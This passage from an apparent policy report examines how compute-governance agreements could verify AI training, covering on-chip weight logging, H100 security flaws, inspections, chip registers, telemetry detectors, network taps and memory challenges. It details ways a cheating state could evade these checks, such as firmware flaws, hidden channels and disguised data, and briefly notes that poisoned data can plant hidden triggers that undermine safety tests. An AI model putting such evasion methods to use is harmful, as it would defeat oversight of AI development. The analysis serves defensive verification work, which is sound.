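There is less evidence on AI chips themselves. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 in its protected mode and examined six routes by which data move between the processor and the GPU. They found leaks or possible leaks, some minor, on five routes and could not assess the other because its software is closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia. On one route the commands were encrypted but some control information was not, which could partly undermine the integrity of the commands. This finding is the most relevant to a log, because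 a flaw that lets the host interfere with what the chip does matters more than a leak of information.

Gu and colleagues also found that 1,042 small fields of the chip's control registers still returned values to the host in the protected mode. They don't know what most of these fields do, because Nvidia doesn't publish the specifications. A Verifier would have the same problem, since much of the firmware is closed too. Gu and colleagues don't list forged attestation reports or stolen identity keys among the weaknesses, but their study didn't cover attacks that involve opening the chip.

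The H100's protected mode also depends on similar protection in the host's processor. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers since 2022 on flaws in the AMD and Intel versions, and note that a breach of the host's protection effectively undermines the GPU's too. This is a problem for Shavit's suggestion of pairing a weaker AI chip with a host that can attest for it.

Manufacturers can fix many firmware flaws with an update, but not those in the first program a chip runs at startup, because it is stored in read-only memory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They conclude that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair. This is one argument for putting recording devices outside the chip.

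### What would an inspector check on a sampled chip?

Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation and signed-firmware checks, but he argues that the Verifier doesn't have to prevent this if it can find the traces afterward. He says most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Ansari also thinks governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than tamper-proofing.

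After drawing a chip from the register, the inspector would do the following:

1. Compare the chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, with the one requested. This shows that it is the right chip and that the Prover has not secretly sold it.
2. Read the log and take out the hashes, which the Verifier later compares with the Prover's transcripts.
3. Check the logging mechanism, including the hardware that verifies the firmware, for signs of physical tampering.

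If the Prover prefers to send its chips to a neutral site, it can remove storage drives and other sensitive parts first.

The Prover might be able to put a chip's serial number on a clean replacement, so the inspector could also ask the chip to sign a random number and check the signature against the certificate the manufacturer issued for that chip. To fool this check, the Prover would have to move the original chip's signing key into the replacement, which would presumably mean opening the original.

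Searching for tampering takes about as many inspections as searching for snapshots. If the Prover had tampered with all 3,800 chips in the example run so that none kept a log, 62 random inspections would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. But if inspectors recognized tampering only half the time, the chance of discovering it would fall to 70%, and raising it to 90% would take about 119 inspections every 30 days. The rate at which inspectors recognize tampering is worth measuring, perhaps by giving them a mixture of altered and untouched chips.

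The argument's most important assumption is that the attack is physical. A Prover that found a flaw in the firmware could turn off the logging without opening the chip, and an inspector with a microscope would see nothing unusual. The same flaw might also work on every chip of that type, while physical tampering takes effort on each one. The cycle counter and the random queries would help, unless the flaw also let the Prover falsify them. If researchers discovered the flaw years later, the Verifier could no longer rely on logs from chips that had it.

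### Open designs and chipmakers that cooperate with the Prover

Many of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said a separate component used only for security would be easier to protect. Baker and colleagues write that leading AI chips lack one and that Nvidia relies on the GPU System Processor, which has many other duties. Gu and colleagues, however, describe the H100's Secure Processor as designed specifically for confidential computing and as the only part of the chip with access to the identity key. But its design is secret, and the chip's security also depends on the other processors in the boot chain.

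If the root of trust, the component that everything else depends on, has a completely open design, the Prover and the Verifier can each search it for flaws and hire others to do the same. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend an open root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for the monitoring processor in their own proposal. Baker and colleagues warn, however, that the component could be a decoy, since a chip might contain a perfect copy of the open design but start its real firmware by another route. The Verifier would have to confirm that the rest of the chip can't start without the component's approval.

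The system software on the hosts needs similar scrutiny, but its size makes this difficult. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than a thousand vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Hypervisors, which keep programs on the same machine apart, can have only tens of thousands of lines. One expert told Baker and colleagues that an existing open-source hypervisor would be suitable for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. An operating system used only for these checks could leave out most of Linux, which might make it small enough for a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Researchers published such a proof for seL4, a small operating system, in 2009.

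Most of these safeguards still rely on an honest chipmaker. Shavit notes that the chipmaker and the Prover might cooperate to create firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging, which he thinks could be an important concern when the Prover is a powerful state. If China wanted to check American H100s, the certificates, the list of revoked certificates and the approved firmware values would all come from Nvidia, an American company. An American Verifier would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

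Baker and colleagues think a Verifier might be able to deal with a chipmaker it doesn't trust, but the work would be considerable:

- **Keys.** The Verifier needs assurance that the chips' secret keys were generated securely and that the chipmaker can't misuse its power to sign updates. A chipmaker that kept copies of the keys could help the Prover sign false entries without touching a chip.
- **Approved firmware values.** The two sides could create these together by simulating a correct startup on a system that keeps the Prover's code private.
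- **The chip's design.** The chipmaker would have to disclose the relevant parts. The Verifier would then check that real chips match the design and that the design itself has no hidden functions.

A laboratory can check whether a chip matches its design by removing the chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by working on a different layer of each of several identical chips, or by examining only the security component. The laboratory should include the memory that holds the first startup program, because that program reports on itself and a tampered version could hide the changes.

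The Verifier would probably have to persuade chipmakers to build most of this into new products. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, on-chip counting of operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. In 2023, Shavit pointed out that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them.

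## What could a cheater hide even if every log were genuine?

If no Prover can forge or delete log entries, inspectors have a true record of what the monitored chips held in memory at random moments. A Prover could still break the agreement by using chips that keep no log, presenting its training as other work, or keeping its runs too small to find. It could also finish a forbidden model before anyone reads the logs.

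### Chips that keep no log

Shavit's guarantee covers only the chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. It leaves out chips that went on sale before the logging firmware existed, chips the agreement exempts, and chips missing from the register of owners. He notes that this unmonitored computing power sets a lower limit on the size of training run the system can reliably detect.

Even a small share of the world's chips is enough for a very large training run. If an agreement exempted 1% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents and one Prover gathered them all, those chips could do $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in a hundred days at full speed, more than twice the compute of Grok 4. A run at twice the EU's threshold would need only about 2,300 chips for the same period, or 0.015% of the total. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips so that they can't work together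 on a large run, but he doesn't offer a way for inspectors to confirm how a data center has connected its chips.

Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones improve. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up less than 6% of the world's computing power in three years. That helps with a rule about the largest runs of the day, but much less with a rule about a fixed capability, because the old chips will still do as many operations and better algorithms will let their owners train more capable models with them.

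People can still count chips that don't keep logs. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately to count chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. These visits wouldn't reveal what the chips compute, but they would make it harder to secretly collect old chips at one site.

### Keeping the register

Inspectors choose chips from the register, so they can never choose an unregistered one. Shavit proposes starting the register at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the kind used for efficient AI training. Monitors could count each plant's output, for instance by filming the key machines continuously. Other countries could detect a new plant by watching sales of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

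The silicon wafers then go to other companies, which cut them up and package the chips. There are more of these companies, so every handover would need secure transport and a record. If a batch disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the register would link its identity number to that owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. Shavit thinks a group of governments would have to run this system, because no single Verifier could monitor the whole supply chain.

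Random inspections also check the register, since an owner can't produce a chip it has secretly sold. Reports of broken chips are harder to check. Suppose 1% of a Prover's 100,000 chips really fail in a year and it reports 2%. It could move 1,000 working chips to an unregistered site, where they could do about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in a year at full speed. Shavit would have a Prover investigated if it loses many chips or damages them beyond recognition. A simple safeguard would be to require the Prover to hand over the remains of every chip it writes off.

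Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find and may each hold only part of a training run. Chips could also help prove their own location by signing replies to servers around the world. The time each reply took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. A Prover that extracted the chip's secret key could send the replies from somewhere else.

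People might also reveal a hidden site. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, suppliers, maintenance staff and finance staff among those who would know about one. They propose programs to reward and protect whistleblowers, but say it is unclear how well these would work, because a state might keep the group of people who know small and loyal.

The register would also need a rule about which chips to include. In a forum commentary on Shavit's paper, Curtis and Wyckoff worry that as AI computing becomes cheaper, people could train harmful models on chips made for other products, such as medical devices. They suggest judging chips by what they can do as well as by what their makers advertise.

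### Telling training from other work

Nobody has a reliable test that lets firmware separate AI training from climate models and other simulations. Shavit suggests that compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs for a chip, could sign programs that don't train neural networks. The compiler would then need such a test itself. Baker and colleagues list several other options for work that isn't AI:

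- The Prover runs it on ordinary processors.
- The Prover does the same task with a neural network, which inspectors can check like any other model.
- The Verifier replays samples of it, as Proof-of-Learning does with training.
- The Verifier classifies it from the code, the way data move, or the layout of the cluster.
- If it isn't secret, the Prover shows it to the Verifier.

Replay looks promising for checking large simulations, because a climate model, like AI training, advances step by step and can restart from a saved state. A weather agency might be willing to share its files. Secret simulations, such as those of weapons, would be much harder to check, since a state might refuse to load them even onto a trusted cluster.

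*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes signed receipts for every job, which should add up to the data center's full capacity. The owner of a simulation cluster could combine a month of receipts into one statement that its chips did no AI work. But Baker and colleagues write that a job may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of a chip's peak speed. A Prover could therefore run a declared job efficiently, claim that it ran inefficiently, and use the spare chip time for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier assume efficient execution, treat any remaining chip time as unexplained, and help honest Provers reach the assumed efficiency.

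#### Recognizing training from its physical effects

Training and inference load a chip differently, which affects its power use and other measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

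Then they tried to defeat the classifier with 20 families of disguise, each time testing it on a family it had not been trained on. For five of the 20, it caught less than 90% of the training. They assume that the operator can't falsify the readings. Logging firmware could help meet that condition by recording the readings itself. Nine four-byte numbers a second would take up only about 3 MB per chip per day.

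Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe to measure the current going into one Nvidia H200. Kimpson, working with the same type of chip, used a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of hidden training.

| Study | Measurement | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise |
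|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Supply current, one chip | At least 99.9% of time windows flagged | Lowest rate 99.9%, but he did not test the hardest disguise in the other two studies |

False alarms would also be a burden. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. At that rate, a data center using 10,000 chips only to answer users' questions would have about 300 wrongly flagged at any time. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more training.

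Kimpson's detector produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but an alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. The alarm was on almost constantly while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the detector may later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Kimpson therefore recommends that the Verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the detector with known training. His tests used one small model on one chip, and the operator did not adapt to the detector.

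Power readings can also put an upper limit on how much undeclared work a cluster could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates that limit for a perfect meter. Energy per operation varies, so the same electricity could power a few energy-intensive operations or many efficient ones. In the worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia A100s, the hidden work could be 1.16 times the most the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. With the paper's strongest additional checks, including a rerun of the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059.

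If H100s behaved like A100s, a fraction of 0.059 of a 100,000-H100 cluster would be the full output of 5,900 chips. In a hundred days those chips could do about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, five times the EU's threshold. The figure is an upper limit, so a cheater might not be able to hide that much in practice.

#### Checking a claim of inference

Weight snapshots could also test the Prover's claim that a chip is only running a finished model. The weights of a finished model don't change, so two snapshots of the same shard a month apart should have the same hash. If the firmware adds no random number before hashing, the Verifier could compare the hashes without seeing any weights. If the hashes differed, the Prover would need to explain why, although it might only have loaded a newer model. The log would also have to cover the small matrices that LoRA trains, because LoRA can leave the original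 weights unchanged. None of the published designs includes this test.

### Runs too small to find

Almost any run big enough to matter would leave a snapshot on at least one chip, but that chip would be hard to find. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a run of 46 chip-days, or about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, has a 99% chance of leaving at least one.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty that would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and fine-tuning above $10^{23}$. By Shavit's formula, a 90% chance of catching fine-tuning at twice that limit would take about 76,000 chip inspections a year for a Prover with 100,000 H100s, and more than 11 million for one with 15 million H100-equivalents. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the larger case would need over 11,000 inspectors, about 40 times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Random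 physical inspections are therefore not a practical way to enforce the fine-tuning limit. Remote reporting of every hash would be cheaper, but the Prover would still have to explain each one, and the Verifier would have to replay enough samples to test the explanations.

Shavit accepts that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause serious harm and that his system doesn't prevent it. Fine-tuning may take very little compute compared with training the starting model. The Verifier could count the compute for both if it required a training proof for the starting model, but models published before the agreement would have no such proof. An agreement could list these models with an estimate of the compute behind each one, and let Provers name them as starting points.

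Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, creates a similar gap. The smaller run may fall well below the threshold while benefiting from a model far above it. If the Prover runs the larger model on logged chips, snapshots taken while that model generates answers will contain its weights. If the Prover buys the answers from another company, its chips will hold only the text, and the Verifier would need to know where that text came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that Provers could show the origin of a sample of their data or, for synthetic data, the program that produced it.

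### Does a log of pretraining still cover what matters?

Most compute thresholds concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then improve the model in post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They can also use more compute at inference, when the finished model produces each answer. Scher and Thiergart analyzed pretraining partly because its size is sometimes a proxy for risk, but they wrote in 2024 that international rules might later have to focus on post-training or inference.

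*The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold is effective only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Better post-training could make the second condition false even if pretraining still needed a large cluster.

Outsiders can't easily measure how far this has already happened, because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between the stages. But if a developer used half of its $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute for reinforcement learning, a rule that counted only pretraining would miss $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 25 times the EU's threshold.

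A chip log doesn't have this limitation, because the firmware records weights regardless of the training stage. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and the chips that generate the model's answers hold a copy of them. The rule could therefore count compute from every stage, including the compute used to generate answers. The Verifier would then need a transcript that covers those answers.

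Inference after training leaves no mark on the weights, but the snapshots can still show roughly how much of it took place. They are a random sample of chip time, so if 30,000 of a month's 300,000 snapshots contain a particular finished model, the chips had that model in memory about 10% of the time, give or take 0.1 percentage points. This could help enforce a cap on how widely a company runs a model. The snapshots wouldn't show what the model was doing, or whether a chip that held it was busy.

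For now, logging weights at every stage of training seems worthwhile, but a threshold that counts only pretraining looks like a poor measure of what auditors should use the log to find.

### Training across many small sites

Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, so developers put them in one building. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately and exchange updates less often, so the groups can be far apart. If all the chips keep logs, distance doesn't change the inspection formula, because the run takes about the same chip time or more and leaves at least as many snapshots. The Verifier would still have to sample all the owners at the same rate, as with any pooled run.

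The main gap is sites that an agreement exempts because they are small. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a computer model to estimate that many sites below the strictest proposed registration limit could together exceed the thresholds in EU and California law. The hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars for the EU threshold and billions for the California one. The estimate extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and nobody is known to have hidden a training run this way.

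Rahman recommends limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, along with chip tracking, checks of financial records and rewards for whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* mentions lowering the size threshold for monitoring, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies. It warns that a lower threshold would make monitoring more intrusive and that capable opponents might evade the traffic checks.

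Renting from several cloud companies could have the same effect, since each would see only a small job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says detecting this would be difficult unless the companies exchanged information. A shared register of logged hashes might help, because the Prover would have to assign each hash to a declared run. The agreement would need to make the customer, as well as the chip owner, responsible for the transcript.

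Sources disagree about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only enough bandwidth to the outside to send and receive text, which allows inference but not efficient joint training. Ansari cites a warning that such limits are increasingly questionable, because training can now work with a hundredth of the former bandwidth. Both views can be right if the limit is strict enough, but the Verifier would have to tighten it whenever new training methods needed less bandwidth.

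Ansari adds that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to spot frontier runs by their physical size. This would affect Shavit's system less than satellite or power monitoring, because its register lists individual chips and doesn't depend on finding large buildings. The advantage disappears if the agreement covers only large clusters. Putting logging firmware on every new data-center chip, including those in small clusters, would preserve the advantage, and small owners could face lighter reporting duties.

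### True records with a false purpose

Replay can confirm that certain code and data produced certain weights, but not that the Prover has described their purpose truthfully. A Prover might declare its real files but describe them misleadingly, for example by disguising biological sequences as another type of data, and every replay would succeed because the training really happened.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether data match their description. Each has a weakness:

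| Check | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Compare the statistics of the data with what is normal for the declared type | Unusual languages, new methods and synthetic data can look odd too |
| Trace a sample back to a public dataset, a supplier or a generating program | Someone may have planted material in the source, or the supplier may be lying |
| Measure how well an existing model predicts the data | Honest but unusual data may score badly |
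| Have a capable AI model inspect the data | The inspecting model may itself need protection from theft |

Requiring public datasets to be old would make planted material less likely, but would also make the trained models worse. For code, the Verifier could ask for a mathematical proof that a program does what the Prover claims, but such proofs restrict how engineers write programs and slow them down. Baker and colleagues say all these checks can support other methods but can't replace them.

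The chance that a sample exposes a cheater also depends on how well the examiner recognizes forbidden material. An examiner who recognizes only half of the disguised items needs a sample twice as large to have the same chance.

Some training data can truthfully be described as either harmless or dangerous. For example, text about software flaws can teach a model both to repair programs and to attack them. In such cases it makes more sense to test the finished model, and the Verifier could do so with the full weights from Shavit's transcript. But Baker and colleagues warn that malicious data can plant a hidden trigger that undermines safety tests, so passing them isn't conclusive.

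A cheater could also add a small amount of data without exceeding the tolerance of the transcript checks. In a run of Grok 4's size, a 1% tolerance would allow $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of hidden training, about twice the compute used to train Google's PaLM. A percentage tolerance that seems strict for a small model can therefore allow a lot of forbidden training in a large one. A fixed limit in tokens or FLOP would avoid this, but the Verifier would need more precise tests to enforce it.

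### Finding out too late

Inspections find evidence of training that has already happened. In the worked example, the forbidden stretch takes 30 days and inspectors check about 62 chips a month. If they spread these checks evenly, they have a 44% chance of finding a snapshot by the middle of the stretch, 80% by the end, and 90% about nine days after it ends. They must then test the transcript and give the Prover time to explain.

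The Prover could copy the finished model during that time. A one-gigabit internet connection could send the weights of a Chinchilla-sized model in under 20 minutes. Shavit says that people could copy such weights without detection and run them on consumer graphics cards, which his system deliberately doesn't monitor. If a copy ran on logged chips, the snapshots would contain its weights, but the Verifier would have to recognize them. Curtis and Wyckoff point out that the system also does nothing about the use of existing models.

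A lower inspection threshold would give the Verifier more time. Scher and Thiergart also suggest closely monitoring the data center and using strong security to keep a model's weights inside it. This would work best when the operator also wants to protect the model from theft, and poorly against a state that wants to move the model elsewhere.

Late discovery also changes the calculation behind deterrence. The earlier formula assumed that a Prover loses its gain $G$ when the Verifier exposes it. If it can keep using a hidden copy, it keeps $G$ either way, and cheating has a negative expected value only when

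$$\varepsilon > \frac{G}{L}$$

where $L$ is the loss from exposure and $\varepsilon$ the chance of detection. When the loss is nine times the gain, the required chance rises only from 10% to 11%. When the two are equal, it rises from 50% to 100%, and when the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter the Prover. An agreement could require the Prover to destroy a forbidden model, but inspectors would have no way to confirm that it had destroyed every copy.

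## Should the record be kept on the chip or outside it?

Shavit's scheme relies on the chip to report on its own work. Some researchers would leave the chip unmodified and record its activity with separate devices around it. Baker and colleagues treat the two approaches as independent layers of verification and think an agreement could use both. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on outside devices and advises researchers to give much lower priority to chips that rival states could both trust.

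### The case for the chip

Firmware on a chip can read the weights, code and data directly. An outside device has to infer them from signals such as network traffic or power use, which Baker and colleagues say leaves room for errors and evasion. For example, a device that logs traffic could capture a sample of the kernels, the small compiled programs that chips run, along with their inputs and outputs. The Verifier would then have to show that the cluster ran the declared training code and nothing else, either by using the declared code to predict what the traffic should contain or by using the kernels to reconstruct the original program. Both approaches are unsolved research problems.

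Encryption makes it harder to keep the record outside the chip. Some newer chips can encrypt the data they send one another, which protects the Prover from theft but makes the traffic unreadable to an outside device. The Prover could share the keys with machines it supervises or leave encryption off in normal use, but either choice may weaken its security.

Baker and colleagues think outside devices are best suited to rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter. Small amounts are more likely to matter later in an agreement, because developers will need less compute over time to reach a given capability. On-chip records could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

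Scher and Thiergart, also at MIRI, rate the feasibility of on-chip weight logging "medium", meaning it needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They estimate that design and implementation would take one to five years, assuming political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. They give partial replay of training runs the same rating and range, and estimate one to six years for a data center that both sides trust. The Verifier also needs replay to interpret the logs, so logging is unlikely to delay the whole scheme much.

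Baker and colleagues allow that existing chips may turn out to be secure enough, although they don't expect it. They would try logging on these chips anyway, because it could make a data center's own records harder to fake.

### The case against the chip

In an on-chip system, the same chip runs the training and monitors it. Baker and colleagues point out that improving the security features could mean delaying or replacing the entire AI chip, or changing its suppliers, when chipmakers are competing on speed. A separate monitoring device can be simpler, and engineers can redesign it without changing the AI chip. It is also cheaper to replace if someone finds a flaw that an update can't fix.

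Cankaya adds that one state may never be able to prove to another that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities added to its silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that examining selected layers may reveal even some subtle analog backdoors, but it is unclear whether that would work here.

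Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The strength of this argument depends on who is checking whom. A government overseeing companies at home may be able to inspect and prosecute the chipmaker, so the Prover would need the chipmaker to take part in a crime. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies cooperate to deceive a rival. In that case, even if a moderate chance of detection were enough to deter violations, the Verifier might not achieve it, because opening more of the Prover's chips wouldn't help if nobody could recognize a backdoor in them.

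### Cankaya's alternative

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own processors. The only parts both must trust are simple ones without computing logic, such as fiber splitters, which are essentially pieces of glass fused together. Either side can examine them under a microscope.

The Prover's chips are divided into groups, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. The system then works as follows:

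1. A network tap on each link copies the passing traffic and hashes it in small groups of packets (the units in which networks carry data). It has no programmable software and doesn't separate one file from another.
2. The tap sends out only the hashes. The Prover receives the same hashes as the Verifier and recomputes them to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The Prover keeps the original traffic, or enough information to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest, which lists the job that each stretch of hashes belongs to.
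4. The Verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated room inside the Prover's data center.
5. The Prover loads the matching traffic into the room. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, each reassemble the files, rerun the work and check it against the rules.
6. The clusters release a result only if they all agree. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

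A Prover that can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied or the equipment may have failed, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the clusters disagree, in which case no result leaves the room. But a dishonest cluster could leak one bit of information each time it fails on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

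Rerunning large models requires powerful AI chips, which both sides may distrust. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple device give such a chip only the inputs to the calculation and withhold the Prover's claimed output. A sabotaged chip would then lack the answer it needed to fake. This might also let the Verifier use the same type of chip as the Prover, which would reduce the noise in a replay.

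The design depends heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to make sure that nobody rewired the taps or carried data around them. The Prover might also send hidden signals through radio waves or power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such channels below about a thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At that speed, smuggling out the weights of a model the size of Chinchilla would take about 35 years. But if each token took 16 bits, the same channel could carry more than five million tokens a day, enough to get useful answers out of a secret model.

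The system doesn't exist yet. Cankaya aims for it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Some components still need to be built, including a hardwired version of the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. The most advanced version that Cankaya knows of runs on a programmable switch, which is harder to secure against tampering by its suppliers.

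### Why training is harder to tap than inference

Text takes up little space. An eight-chip server that answers users' requests at 8,000 tokens a second, with four bytes per token, sends out 32 kB a second. Cankaya's cost estimate for taps assumes that the links carry at most a hundred times as much traffic as the expected requests and answers, which would be about 3.2 MB a second for this server's answers.

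In training, servers also have to exchange gradients. In the 100,000-chip cluster used earlier to estimate costs, each chip has a 7.8 GB shard, so an eight-chip server produces about 62 GB of gradients at every step. With a common method of combining gradients across the cluster, the server sends about twice that amount, or 125 GB, every 4.58 seconds. That is 27 GB a second, more than 8,000 times the traffic in the inference example. This figure doesn't include the data that chips exchange when they share one copy of the model.

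Baker and colleagues estimate that connections between servers carry around 100 GB a second, while the links from a chip to its memory or to neighboring chips carry terabytes a second. At 100 GB a second, a tap that stored everything would fill a 1 TB disk every ten seconds. Tapping the faster links would require engineers to redesign proprietary hardware, some of it inside the same package as the chip. Taps between servers are easier to add but capture less data.

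The Prover would have to keep the plaintext of whatever the taps hashed. Gradient traffic in the hypothetical cluster would be about 29 million TB a day, compared with 78 TB for the on-chip weight snapshots. To stay at 78 TB, the taps could hash only about a quarter of a second of traffic per server per day, at moments the Prover couldn't predict. Cankaya also expects that taps on these links would have to sample at random. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether simple fiber splitters work reliably at the speeds of these links.

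The alternative is to tap only the links around the whole training cluster, which would mainly record the training data going in and the checkpoints coming out. Checkpoints in the imaginary cluster would average about 17 GB a second in total, sent in bursts. These records would prevent the Prover from changing its checkpoints or data later, but the Prover could still disguise them, so the Verifier would rely on replay to detect a false account.

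For inference, the monitored groups can be as small as a few hundred chips. The heavy traffic then stays inside each group, and the taps record the tokens going in and out. Training would need either a very large group or taps on the fastest links. A weight snapshot needs neither, because the firmware copies a shard of the weights from the chip's own memory.

Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping errors fairly small might take one tap or sensor for every data-center AI chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. One device per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

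### Memory challenges

Taps record data in transit, but they can't show what stays in a machine's memory. Cankaya would optionally add memory challenges, in which a device controlled by the Verifier asks a machine for randomly chosen pieces of data that the Prover claims it holds. The machine has to answer faster than it could fetch the data from elsewhere.

Reading from a server's own main memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000, and even a very fast solid-state disk takes about 3,000. The timing of a well-configured network card normally varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. However, Cankaya knows of no one who has told one AI server's memory from another's by timing the answers over a network.

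The device could also use memory challenges to show that a machine has no room for hidden data. It would fill all the memory with random numbers, which can't be compressed, and then ask for some of them back. If the machine returned them quickly enough, it must have overwritten whatever was there before. Checking the memory of a whole group of chips this way would take tens of minutes, and checking the group's disks would take hours. The Verifier would also have to make sure the machine couldn't borrow memory from another one.

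Fixed weights are easier to check with a challenge than weights in training, which change every few seconds. During training, the Verifier would have to ask about data that stay fixed for a while, such as a batch of training examples, or briefly pause the run. A challenge also shows only what the machine held at that moment, while a random snapshot can catch weights that the Prover never declared.

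### What about a plain register?

The simplest record is a register in which the data center lists every job its chips ran. Scher and Thiergart discuss a basic version that gives each job's type of work, model, project and size. They think a Prover could probably fake it by listing one large training run as several small jobs, even if the Verifier also measured properties such as power use.

A more detailed register would contain the full training transcript of every run. Scher and Thiergart rate this "high" for feasibility and estimate that it would take less than a year, since it doesn't need any major new technology. Checking the transcripts is much harder, because it requires replaying training in a place both sides accept. Scher and Thiergart suggest that closer access could make up for missing technology in the meantime. For example, inspectors could read the code that the chips run,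 although the Prover might see this as a serious security risk.

Replay can test whether a listed run is real, but the Prover could still leave a run off the list. Chip logs and taps would give the Verifier records that the Prover didn't write and would have to explain.

| Record | What it records | What the Verifier must trust | Can it cover old chips? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip log | Hashes of weight shards at random moments | The chip's design, keys and firmware | Perhaps, through a firmware update, but with weaker protection | Chips without the firmware, disguised weights, false data |
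| Network taps | Hashes of traffic on monitored links | Its own taps and processors, and the guarding of cables and buildings | Yes | Work inside a monitored group, encrypted traffic, hidden channels |
| Memory challenges | Whether a machine holds certain data, or has room for more | Its own timing device, and limits on borrowing memory | Probably, but nobody has shown this for AI servers | What the machine computes, and anything it holds between challenges |
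| Basic register | The Prover's summary of each job | The Prover's word | Yes | Runs split into small jobs, runs left out |
| Detailed register | Full transcripts | The replay cluster and the tests for false transcripts | Yes | Runs left out, convincing false transcripts |

Every method in the table also depends on a reliable register of chips.

### How the records could check each other

Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the methods closest to ready and perhaps adding on-chip checks later. A detailed register could come early, with taps and chip logs added as they become available.

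Suppose a Prover declares a month of inference on 2,000 H100s but secretly uses them for training. If the chip logs work, they will record the weights changing. If the Prover has falsified the logs through a firmware flaw, it still has to move gradients between servers. With taps around every group of 256 chips, the gradients would have to cross tapped links, and the Verifier could tell from the volume of traffic, without reading its contents, that there was far too much for inference. Even a training method that used a hundredth of the usual bandwidth could send about 270 MB a second per server, compared with 3.2 MB a second in the inference example.

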